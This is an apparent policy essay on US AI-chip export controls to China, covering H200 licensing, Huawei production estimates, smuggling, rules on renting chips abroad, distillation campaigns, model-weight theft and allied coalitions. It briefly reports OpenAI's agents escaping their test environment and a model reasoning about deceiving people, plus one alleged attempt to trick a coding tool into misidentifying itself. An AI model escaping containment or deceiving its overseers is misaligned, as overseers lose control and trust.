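The H200 decision was the largest retreat. The chip has over six times the processing power of the H20 and nine times the maximum the thresholds allow, according to McGuire. Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, had argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China would help their Chinese competitors. The January rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. Sellers could ship China no more than half as many chips as they sold to American customers, an outside laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the government imposed a 25% tariff on them.

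BIS then approved nearly 880,000 chips, according to House committee records described in Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. BIS did limit some sales, approving 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips Alibaba asked for. But more than 30% of the approved chips were for companies that the Pentagon has at some point listed as linked to China's military. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed his staff to approve sales faster. One approved buyer, New Matrix, had an address in an empty building near Beijing, and the property managers had no record of the company when The New York Times visited, according to Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got approved to buy Nvidia chips*.

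Beijing then did much of the restricting itself. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that in August China let the first deliveries through to ByteDance and Tencent under its own case-by-case import licenses, but that most of each company's American-approved allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Several large Chinese internet companies got about 10,000 chips each.

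On November 17 Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China, without explaining why. It had sold $2.4 billion of them in the quarter that ended in October. Financial Express reports that Reuters put the number of H200s waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland at about 600,000. Nvidia's sales seem too low for that many chips. Sales in the previous quarter were less than 1% of its data center revenue, so the two quarters total less than $3.5 billion. That is under $6,000 per chip, while Nvidia's current B300 costs about $40,000. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet booked most of the chips as sales, or the count is wrong.

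Going into December 2026, American rules allowed licensed H200 sales, but Nvidia wasn't selling any, and Beijing was letting in few of the chips already sent. The administration was also getting stricter about middlemen. In late November it blacklisted Megaspeed. The Washington Post called Megaspeed a key firm in a scandal over Nvidia's sales, in a headline listed by the Council on Foreign Relations.

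### How much computing power China can make

Anthropic's paper says that Huawei will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. These are the high-case figures from McGuire's December 2025 study. He multiplied the performance of each chip, taken from the two companies' published plans, by the number he expected them to make. For the high case, he doubled the most generous public estimates of Huawei's production. In his middle case, Huawei's output starts below 3% of Nvidia's and falls to 1% in 2027.

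In 2026, Epoch AI instead worked out how many chips Huawei could build from each source of memory. It then converted them into "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia's 2022 flagship chips that would supply the same processing power.

| Estimate | Main assumption | Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire, middle case | 1 million Huawei chips in 2026, 2 million in 2027 | Under 3%, falling to 1% in 2027 |
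| McGuire, high case | 2 million in 2026, 4 million in 2027 | 4% in 2026, 2% in 2027 |
| Epoch AI, all memory sources | 1.5 million in 2026 | Under 4% in 2026, 6% at the very most |
| Epoch AI, Chinese-made HBM only | Memory factories expand as planned | About 1% through 2028 |

McGuire thought his high case was very aggressive, but Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, exactly his high figure and four times what the US government had expected. People may underestimate Huawei's production again, but it is still far below Nvidia's. Epoch AI's central estimate for 2026 is 880,000 H100-equivalents from Huawei and 23 million from Nvidia. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each has roughly a seventh of the computing power.

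Chip counts are also a poor measure of how well the chips work together. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, and when DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips, it couldn't complete a run even with Huawei engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia. But Huawei links far more chips into one system than Nvidia does. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 chips, though it draws nearly four times as much power as comparable Nvidia systems, according to Tom's Hardware. The extra power use matters less in China, where electricity is abundant and cheap. Huawei's chips seem better suited to running models than to training them. At Epoch AI's assumed prices, a dollar buys as much memory bandwidth from Huawei as from Nvidia.

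An Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China that China's ability to build competitive AI systems at scale "is a fact", and pointed to leading Chinese models that run well on Chinese hardware. Nvidia was lobbying to sell to China at the time, so it had a commercial interest in saying so. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't refute the estimates, because China could run a good model on a few good systems but would need millions of chips to match American developers.

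### The ratio of total compute

A country's annual chip output is only part of the computing power available to it. Chinese companies also own chips they bought before the bans, chips Nvidia designed to comply with export rules, and smuggled chips. They rent others abroad.

A rough calculation from Epoch AI's work on smuggling suggests that the rest of the world had about 11 times as much compute as China at the end of 2025. The work implies that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories. Adding the median estimate of 660,000 smuggled ones gives about 1.9 million. Epoch AI says the smuggled chips were roughly 3% of the world's stock, which makes that stock about 22 million. The ratio could be from 7 to 14 across Epoch AI's range for smuggling.

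Some of the rest of the world's compute isn't American, so the American advantage is somewhat smaller. This estimate is close to the tenfold advantage Astral Codex Ten gives, and it doesn't rely on the study Anthropic cites, which assumes tighter future restrictions to reach its ratio of 11. But nobody has a complete count of compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses compute unless it makes sellers collect information about their customers, and expresses hope that officials keep a credible secret estimate.

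### Smuggling

Estimates of smuggling vary widely because successful smugglers leave few records. In a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000 (CNAS, *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China*, 2025). They used a probabilistic model based on press reports and other public evidence, including 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claims about stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though the researchers call the data patchy and likely unreliable.

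Epoch AI's estimate covers chips smuggled into China up to the end of 2025. It starts from the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents described as missing or diverted in indictments and investigative reports. Since many shipments go undetected, Epoch AI puts the true figure between 290,000 and 1.6 million with 90% confidence. At the upper end, most of China's compute would be smuggled. Customs records offer a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. A gap of more than $3 billion is consistent with large-scale smuggling, although countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons.

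The Supermicro case is a detailed example of how smugglers get around checks on buyers. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the California server maker Super Micro Computer, along with a manager in its Taiwan office and a contractor, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* sets out the alleged scheme:

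1. A company in Southeast Asia ordered servers and claimed to be the final user. It bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025.
2. The manufacturer sent the servers, many of them assembled in the United States, through Taiwan to Southeast Asia.
3. A shipping company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. In a few weeks of April and May 2025, at least $510 million worth went this way.
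4. The conspirators filled a rented warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas for the manufacturer's auditors to see. They later used some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection, after Sun and a broker had used a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers onto them.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to The Indian Express (*Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin (2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The manager was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which has cut ties with all three.

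If each chip accounted for about $40,000 of a server's price, $2.5 billion would buy about 60,000 chips, around a tenth of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling. A single front company could therefore make up a significant share of the national total. Even a successful prosecution doesn't bring the chips back, but the case suggests an easy way to improve inspections. An inspector who switched on a few of the servers would have found that they didn't work.

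C4ADS (2026), a research group, used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users. One is direct purchase by universities and research institutions, which catching smugglers would not stop.

If nobody had smuggled any chips, the rest of the world would have had about 17 times China's compute at the end of 2025 instead of 11 times. Assuming, as before, that compute grows fivefold a year, that would have added three or four months to the lead in compute, or about seven if Epoch AI's upper estimate of smuggling is right. The gain in models would probably have been smaller, since Chinese models lag by much less than the compute figures imply. A few months is still a large gain for a coalition whose lead in models may be only six months.

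### Whether controls help China become self-sufficient

Critics say the controls have backfired by giving Huawei a captive market, persuading Beijing that it could never rely on American chips, and pushing Chinese laboratories to use computing power more efficiently. Sales figures partly support this. The research firm Bernstein expects Chinese companies to supply 55% of China's AI chips in 2027, up from 17% in 2023, and to have more capacity than the country needs by 2028, according to Forkast. In May 2026 Huang said that Nvidia had "largely conceded" the Chinese market to Huawei.

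A country's chipmakers can gain market share while its total supply shrinks, though. Suppose a country makes one million chips and imports four million, so its own factories supply 20%. If imports fall to one million and domestic output stays the same, the factories' share rises to 50% while the country's total supply falls from five million chips to two million. Bernstein's forecast of excess capacity is a stronger claim, but it depends on what counts as demand. A laboratory that has planned around a shortage may ask for far fewer chips than an American competitor would use.

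Anthropic replies that China was already trying to become self-sufficient. Beijing launched its national chip investment fund and its Made in China 2025 program years before the controls began in October 2022. The controls therefore did not create the ambition, but they may still have affected how fast China pursued it. Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20–25% of its revenue in China, so Chinese developers were evidently happy to buy American chips even though their government wanted self-sufficiency. Now they have to use Huawei's chips, and every fault they report helps Huawei improve its software.

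Chinese executives give better evidence that the controls hurt. McGuire notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to compute its biggest constraint, most recently in a December 2025 technical paper. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying controlled American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's own chip industry. Executives may exaggerate a shortage to explain weaker models or to get more help from Beijing. But admitting weakness in public doesn't help them raise money, and their complaints fit the production estimates. However, they can judge their own shortage better than they can predict how strong China's chip industry will be in 2032.

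Beijing's conduct since the H200 decision supports the critics. In December 2025 McGuire argued that China's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a tactic to get better chips. Washington then offered much better chips, and Beijing still let in only a few. It may be waiting for even newer chips, but it seems more likely that protecting Chinese chipmakers has become a goal in itself. If so, the argument for selling H200s to keep China dependent on American technology is also weak, because Beijing won't let its companies become dependent again.

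A rough calculation puts an upper limit on how much the backlash has mattered so far. If China had been free to buy 20% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026, in line with its share of Nvidia's revenue before the bans, it would have received 4.6 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's entire output is 0.88 million. Even if Huawei would have made nothing without the controls, China would have lost about five times as much compute as it gained. This calculation ignores smuggling and the limits on Nvidia's production, but their effects would have to be very large to reverse the result.

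The efficiency argument is harder to test. A shortage of chips probably makes engineers more careful with compute, but it also slows the search for better algorithms, as Anthropic argues. When a Chinese laboratory publishes an efficient method, American companies can also use it, on about ten times as much hardware. A method that Chinese laboratories kept secret would be more of a threat.

So the controls have made China weaker in AI hardware now and have probably made its chip industry stronger in the long run. Whether this is a good trade depends on when the hardware matters most.

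### The timing problem

Stockpiling delays the effect of a control. In the last months of 2024, before the December restrictions on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) took effect, Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM. Huawei was still building chips with that memory in 2026, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out by the end of the year. Huawei had also obtained nearly three million logic dies that TSMC made for it illicitly in 2023 and 2024. Governments that announce a control in advance, or take months to negotiate it, give the rival time to stockpile.

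Once the stockpiles are gone, the gap should widen for a while. In 2026 Nvidia will add more computing power than the whole world had at the end of 2025, while Huawei will add less than half of what China had then. If those were the only additions, the rest of the world would go from having 11 times China's computing power to about 15 times. If all 880,000 chips that BIS approved had been H200s and had reached China, they would have roughly doubled what Huawei supplied.

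The control then weakens as Chinese companies build substitutes. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has access to 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese factories, but will have only 11 times as much in 2028. By 2030, on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Huawei could make 12–18 million H100-equivalents a year. That would still be at most 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028, but many times Huawei's current output.

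Restrictions on machines should last longer, because China probably won't have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. Huawei already plans to get around them by stacking one layer of logic on top of another, which would fit more transistors into the same area without finer printing. Most of the bonding and alignment tools for this aren't under export control. Besi, a leading maker of bonding machines, earned about 27% of its revenue in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the last quarter. Huawei's first AI chips to use this method should arrive in 2030, but the company hasn't yet shown that it can stack large, hot AI dies without ruining most of them.

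On these estimates, the present controls have most of their effect between about 2026 and 2030, which gives people who expect dangerous AI in those years a strong reason to support them. If dangerous AI arrives in the late 2030s instead, China may by then have a large chip industry that no foreign government can cut off.

Two people who agree on how export controls affect the lead could still disagree about the controls because they expect dangerous AI at different times. Suppose that controls add six months to the lead if dangerous AI arrives between 2027 and 2030, but take three months off it if dangerous AI arrives later, because China has built up its chip industry faster in response. Someone who gives the early period a 50% chance and the later one 40% expects a gain of 0.5 × 6 − 0.4 × 3 = 1.8 months. Someone who gives them 20% and 75% expects a loss of about one month. The six- and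 three-month figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates of either.

The date also affects which controls to tighten. New restrictions on machines in 2027 would have little effect on a system that Chinese developers train in 2028, because SMIC would keep using the machines it already has. A government that expects trouble that soon should concentrate on finished chips and memory, by granting fewer licenses and improving inspections. If it thinks it has ten years, it should put more effort into restricting lithography machines, spare parts and the bonding tools that China can still buy freely.

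## Closing off remote computing, model copying and theft

A Chinese company can benefit from a restricted chip without owning it. It can rent computing time in another country, train its own model on an American model's answers, or steal the American model. Controls on selling chips do little to prevent this, so a coalition that wants to keep its lead also needs other measures.

### Renting chips abroad

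American export law requires a license to send a controlled item out of the United States, to send it from one foreign country to another, or to transfer it within a foreign country. When a company in Beijing rents computing power in Malaysia, the chips don't cross a border or change hands. The company sends in data and instructions and gets back a trained model. BIS used to advise that its rules did not cover selling this service, because the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that guidance.

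In October 2023 BIS banned exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but it didn't say whether renting counted. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies couldn't buy the best chips but apparently could rent them, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips. Smugglers probably took some of those chips on to China, but Chinese customers had less need for smuggled chips if they could rent. In May 2025 BIS warned suppliers about data centers that train models for Chinese companies. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS treated such training as a warning sign of military-intelligence use or weapons of mass destruction, but did not call it a violation in itself.

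National totals overstate China's chip shortage because Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. The estimate that the rest of the world has about 11 times China's compute counts only chips inside China. If Chinese companies also rented 500,000 H100-equivalents abroad, the ratio would fall to about 8. Assuming compute grows fivefold a year, that would shorten the rest of the world's lead by two months. If they rented as much as they have at home, the lead would shrink by about six months. Both rental amounts are hypothetical. The real amount is unknown because sellers have not had to collect the information needed to calculate it.

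In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act 369 to 22. The bill would give BIS clear authority over rented computing, but it had still not become law in November, when the administration acted without it.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS announced *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on November 15, and the rule took effect on November 19. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center abroad if they know it will supply more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or 21 other countries under American arms embargoes. An operator that later takes on such customers also needs a license, even though the chips haven't moved, because BIS counts the change of use as a transfer. Data centers that were already serving these customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one.

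A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so a Chinese company can't escape the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. Suppliers must also obtain the data center's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in China owns or controls them directly or indirectly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) takes this to mean that control matters as well as ownership. The rule also covers a non-Chinese customer that trains models for a Chinese company. If a data center can't or won't provide the information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew about the prohibited use.

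The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which National Law Review converts to 758 H100s or 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training of its V3 model, on chips with the same processing power as an H100. A cluster just under the limit could have done that in about five months, but training a frontier model of 2026 would take far more chips.

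There are several ways around the rule. BIS adds up computing power only across data centers that operate as a single linked system, so a Chinese company might rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites. That wouldn't work well for one large training run, but it would be enough for serving customers or running many small experiments. National Law Review points out that chips installed inside the United States have not been exported, so the text doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents them. BIS also exempts systems that only rank or recommend content, as long as the supplier reports the arrangement. A social media company may therefore keep renting chips to choose which videos people see, and an inspector would have to check that it isn't also using them to train a model.

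The rule also requires a license for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company or belongs to one. How much all this slows China will depend on which licenses BIS grants. It will decide case by case, and it approved nearly 880,000 chips for sale to China itself. BIS also seems not to have wanted the rule. In its announcement, BIS (2026) unusually stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

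Companies may challenge the new rule in court. BIS had supported the House bill, apparently because it thought it needed new authority, and WilmerHale doubts that existing law covers everything BIS now claims. BIS also asserts that the 2023 rule always applied where a Chinese company used more than half of a data center's computing power, and it wants companies that broke that rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable. The dispute affects cases such as the allegation that Moonshot used advanced chips in Thailand. If Moonshot rented the chips, the old guidance did not treat that as an export to Moonshot, but under the new reading a supplier may have broken the law if Moonshot was the data center's main user.

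The rule also has drawbacks for the coalition. Data centers in Southeast Asia will lose Chinese customers and may buy Huawei chips to keep them. Holland & Knight warns that chip designers in Israel face immediate disruption, because another part of the rule restricts foreign factories' work for designers outside an approved list of countries. Rented chips are also easier to control than sold ones. An American company that sells a chip to a Chinese laboratory permanently loses control of it, while a data center operator can monitor what a tenant is doing and cut off access in a crisis. If the coalition licensed some rentals on condition of such monitoring, it would give up part of its lead in compute but learn much more about what Chinese developers are training.

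### What a model's answers can teach

To distill a stronger model, a developer sends it many questions, stores the answers, throws out the bad ones and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Answers that include the reasoning are much more useful than conclusions alone, because the new model can learn the steps too. The developer can also use the stronger model to grade the new model's attempts.

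DeepSeek's technical report on R1 gives an idea of how well training on a stronger model's output works. DeepSeek trained one version of a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, in which the model practices on problems and is rewarded for correct answers. It trained another version on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning by R1. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the first version solved 47% and the second 73%, still short of R1's 80%. Learning from a stronger model was far more effective than practice, at least for a small model. But DeepSeek could see all of R1's reasoning, while American companies usually hide or summarize their models' reasoning.

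A developer that trains its model on another model's answers doesn't get that model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its training data or the methods its developers used. The new model also learns little about subjects that nobody asked about. The developer still has to start with a capable model, which it must train with its own chips on trillions of tokens, the units of text that models process. Distillation therefore saves much of the work of finishing a model but very little of the work of training the one it starts from.

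### The evidence of distillation

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, no more than a busy programmer might produce, which helps explain why such campaigns are hard to spot.

The US government made a broader accusation in September. In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI allege that six named companies together extracted billions of tokens in millions of requests, "likely with Chinese government awareness". China denies the accusations. The entry for Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, follows the account in Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

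| Company | When | American models it allegedly used | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models | Reasoning, writing, legal work, agent functions |
| Moonshot | Since at least mid-2025 | Many, including GPT-4o for Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3 | Software engineering, mathematics |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude models and GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer service, image creation |
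| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini models | Reasoning, software engineering |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude and GPT-5 models | Coding, agent functions |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

American companies don't offer their best models in China, so these developers allegedly reached them through "transfer stations", gray-market services that forward requests and hide their origin. They bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among teams and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. The agencies add that MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

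Some details in the advisory can't be right as written. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August and Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of V3. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download and build on for free. These mistakes don't refute the main accusation, which fits what Anthropic says it found in its own records, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory for exactly which company copied which model.

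### How many months distillation saves

Nobody seems to have measured how much time distillation saves. The agencies say only that it makes development times "significantly shorter". They call distillation the core of these companies' strategy because the campaigns are large and sophisticated, but a company may copy on a large scale without gaining much.

Chinese developers are 17 months behind in compute, but their models trail by only four to eight months. The difference, about 9 to 13 months, is a rough ceiling on the time distillation saves them, because it also includes the time saved by every other shortcut, such as published research and rented chips. Distillation's own share could be most of a year or only a few weeks.

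Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 at website code, which American models will write for anyone, but was far behind American models at attacking software, which their developers often train them to refuse to help with. We would expect this pattern if distillation mattered a lot, but also if website code were simply easier to learn. Anthropic published its safety report on Fable 5 in June 2026 and K3 was out by July, so if Moonshot did use Fable 5's answers, it probably did so in the last few weeks of training. Those answers then couldn't explain most of what K3 can do, but they would show how quickly a follower can take advantage of a new release.

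A government could get a better answer by training two copies of an open-weight model, one with answers from a frontier model and one without, and measuring how much extra compute the copy trained without them needs to match the other. It could also cut off the transfer stations and see whether Chinese models fall further behind over the next year.

### Restricting who may use frontier models

The agencies want AI companies to verify customers' identities more strictly, share information about suspicious accounts, and look for signs of copying, such as round-the-clock use and new subscriptions that immediately reach their limits. Companies can also make their models' answers less useful for training other models. The suggestions Help Net Security lists include limiting how deeply a model reasons, varying its style, and moving suspected copiers to a weaker model without telling them.

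These measures would also affect honest customers. A business that uses AI agents to process orders day and night looks much like a company collecting training data, and if its provider wrongly suspects it, the business may get worse answers without knowing it. Safety researchers outside the companies often send models thousands of strange questions, so they could trigger the same defenses and test a weaker model than the one sold to customers. Hiding a model's reasoning makes the model harder to copy, but outsiders are then less likely to notice if it is reasoning about how to deceive them.

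A company can go further and give its best model only to selected partners, as Anthropic did at first with Mythos Preview. This stops most distillation because there are few accounts to watch, but the company gives up a lot of income and everyone else has to find another model. Chinese open-weight models are the obvious choice, as Hugging Face found after the July break-in, because they are cheap and nobody can withdraw them. If many American companies turned to them, the country would come to depend on models with weak safeguards, and the next versions might come with conditions set in Beijing.

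Strict identity checks on users of the few most capable models are probably worth these drawbacks, since rivals could learn the most from copying those models. The same checks make less sense for older models that Chinese developers can already match.

### Stealing the finished model

A frontier model may cost billions of dollars to develop, but it is stored as data that can be copied. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, which an ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second could transfer in a little over six hours. The American lead disappears as soon as a thief can get the stolen model running, because the thief then has all of its abilities, including those its developers never released. The thief can also remove the model's safeguards with further training.

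Someone who steals a model still needs chips to run it, and a country with a tenth as many chips as its rival can run about a tenth as many copies. That would be a serious handicap in automating AI research, where thousands of copies might work at once, but much less of one in a cyberattack that needs only a few.

Laboratories can make theft harder by limiting outgoing traffic from the computers that hold the weights. At ten megabits per second, copying a model of K3's size would take about 26 days, which would give guards time to notice. The model could still answer customers, since text takes up very little space. Laboratories can also give fewer employees access to the weights and require two people to approve any copy.

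The public evidence suggests that the leading laboratories could stop most criminals but not a determined effort by a major intelligence service. In 2024 Aschenbrenner complained that they treated security as an afterthought. That year researchers at RAND, an American think tank, described five levels of protection for model weights, the highest of which is meant to withstand the most capable states. Anthropic tightened its security in 2025 but did not commit to stopping state programs that specifically targeted the company. Laboratories may have improved since then without announcing it. But OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment in July 2026, which is a reason to doubt how well the company controls its own systems.

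The law does little to prevent model theft. The diffusion rule of January 2025 would have required licenses to export advanced model weights, but the November 2026 rule removed that control. A license requirement wouldn't stop a thief anyway. Its removal matters more for American companies that want to keep copies of their models in foreign data centers, which would give them more people and buildings to secure.

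Research secrets are harder to guard than weights because researchers carry them in their heads. A laboratory can divide its work so that few people know the whole method, screen its staff and publish less. All of this slows the laboratory down, and strict screening would drive away some of the many talented researchers from China, who might then take what they know to a Chinese competitor. Publishing less would also make it harder for outside scientists to find mistakes, including mistakes about safety. A laboratory could reduce this problem by continuing to publish its safety methods while withholding those that make its models more capable.

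### Pausing while rivals can copy

In the earlier example, China was 6 points behind on an index and needed nine months to catch up on its own, so American companies could pause for nine months to work on safety before losing their lead. If distillation lets Chinese companies gain 12 points a year until they reach the American level, the pause can last only six months. If Chinese companies steal the best American model, American companies would have hardly any time.

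A good objection to this is that distillation can bring a follower close to the leader but can't take it much further. If the agencies are right that copying is the core of the Chinese strategy, Chinese progress should slow down whenever American progress does, because there is less new work to copy. Chinese companies would then be less likely to race ahead during an American pause than American officials fear.

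But the objection holds only if the leader pauses early enough. Once an American company releases a model that could, for example, do most AI research by itself, Chinese developers can immediately start collecting its answers, and they keep those answers even if the company later pauses. They would get some of the model's research ability without the safety work its developers did. A company that expects its next model to be dangerous would do better to set up security for the weights before training, and to keep the model off the market until the safety work is done. It would then earn nothing from the model while paying for that work.

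## Building and holding the coalition

Essential steps in the AI chip supply chain take place in the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, so the United States needs allies to stop China from replacing American products with foreign ones. Allies can also pool chips, money and researchers with the United States, and as a group they have more to offer outsiders who might otherwise help China get around the controls.

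### Suppliers, democracies and joint projects

A supplier coalition needs the fewest members. For chips, the most important governments are those of the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. How many of them must agree depends on the product. The Dutch government can by itself stop sales of EUV machines, but high-bandwidth memory has three main suppliers, and any one of them could fill an order that the others refused.

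Suppose that each supplier has a 90% chance of keeping to a ban for five years, independently of the others. A ban on a product with one supplier has a 90% chance of lasting, but a ban on a product with three has only a 73% chance (0.9³). If the rival needs both products and can't make either, it gets what it needs only if both bans fail, which has about a 3% chance (0.10 × 0.27). One defector therefore does much less damage when the coalition restricts several stages of production. Finished chips are the exception, because a country that resells them lets the rival skip every stage.

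Fear of China and American pressure both hold the suppliers together. The United States claims the right to restrict foreign goods made with American technology, and ASML's machines contain American parts. Even so, a member can be slow to join, which can do some of the same damage as defecting. In January 2023 the Dutch government agreed to restrict some of the older DUV machines, but its rules took effect only in September. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of that year to 46% in the third, though ASML attributed part of the rise to a backlog of older orders.

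A political coalition of democracies, like the one Amodei proposes, would be wider. Many governments would have to agree to it. Common values would give them a reason to stay, but a democracy can still elect a government that wants more trade with China. Most members wouldn't have a monopoly they could withdraw, so one departure wouldn't end a control outright. But the country that left could host chips that Chinese companies rent, or become a stop on a smuggling route.

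In a joint development project, governments would build frontier models together. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis (2023) proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium with the exclusive right to build the most advanced AI, whose members would ban such work everywhere else. Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill (2025) instead looked to Intelsat, the satellite consortium founded in 1964, as a model. Intelsat gave allies a stake and some influence but kept the United States in control, with the American partner starting with 61% of the votes.

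Allies would add little compute to such a project. If compute grows fivefold a year, partners who added 20% to the American total would lengthen the lead in compute by about six weeks (ln 1.2 / ln 5 = 0.11 years). Merging four equally large American laboratories would give the combined project a lead of about ten months over any one of them. Most of the gain would therefore come from American companies, which have strong commercial reasons to refuse. A joint project is also the most exposed to defection, since a partner that leaves takes its researchers' knowledge and perhaps a copy of the model.

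### The CoCom precedent

Western governments ran a supplier coalition for most of the Cold War. In 1949 the United States and its European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which kept lists of weapons, nuclear items and industrial goods that members would not freely sell to communist countries. Japan joined in 1952, and CoCom eventually had 17 members. It had no treaty or inspectors. Each government wrote the lists into its own law and policed its own companies.

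CoCom worked by consensus, so any member could veto a change to the lists or another government's request for an exception to let a company sell a listed item. For less sensitive items, governments could approve sales themselves. These exceptions kept the group together because members didn't have to choose between an important sale and leaving, but they also weakened the embargo. In the 1970s the United States asked for more exceptions than any other member, according to the political scientist Michael Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* (1992), which made it harder for Washington to demand restraint from others. Members sometimes stopped complying, as in 1957, when Britain dropped the rule that controls on China should be stricter than those on the Soviet Union and most of the others followed.

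In the best-known breach, Toshiba Machine, a Japanese manufacturer, sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the controllers for the sale, which took place in the early 1980s. Toshiba Machine got its export license by describing the machines as a simpler model. An employee of a trading company that had worked on the deal reported it to CoCom in late 1985. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine, accepted its denial, and made arrests only in 1987, after the United States pressed them with more evidence. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and Congress then barred products from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg from the American market for several years.

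The committee's members took years to uncover and punish the sale, and by then the machines were in use in a Leningrad shipyard. How much the machines helped is disputed, since the Soviet navy had already begun launching quieter submarines. The case still shows why a consensus rule can't prevent defection. Japan and Norway had both agreed to the ban, but their officials failed to notice, or didn't look hard enough, when a company lied.

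Assessments of CoCom are mixed. The Swedish economist Gunnar Adler-Karlsson concluded in 1968 that the early, very broad embargo had done little harm to the Soviet economy. Mastanduno thinks CoCom worked best when the United States limited the controls to militarily important goods and followed the rules itself. A panel of the American national academies estimated in 1987 that, in a single year, export controls had cost the United States about $9 billion and eliminated 188,000 jobs. The Soviet Union stayed years behind in computers, but its planned economy would probably have kept it behind even without the controls.

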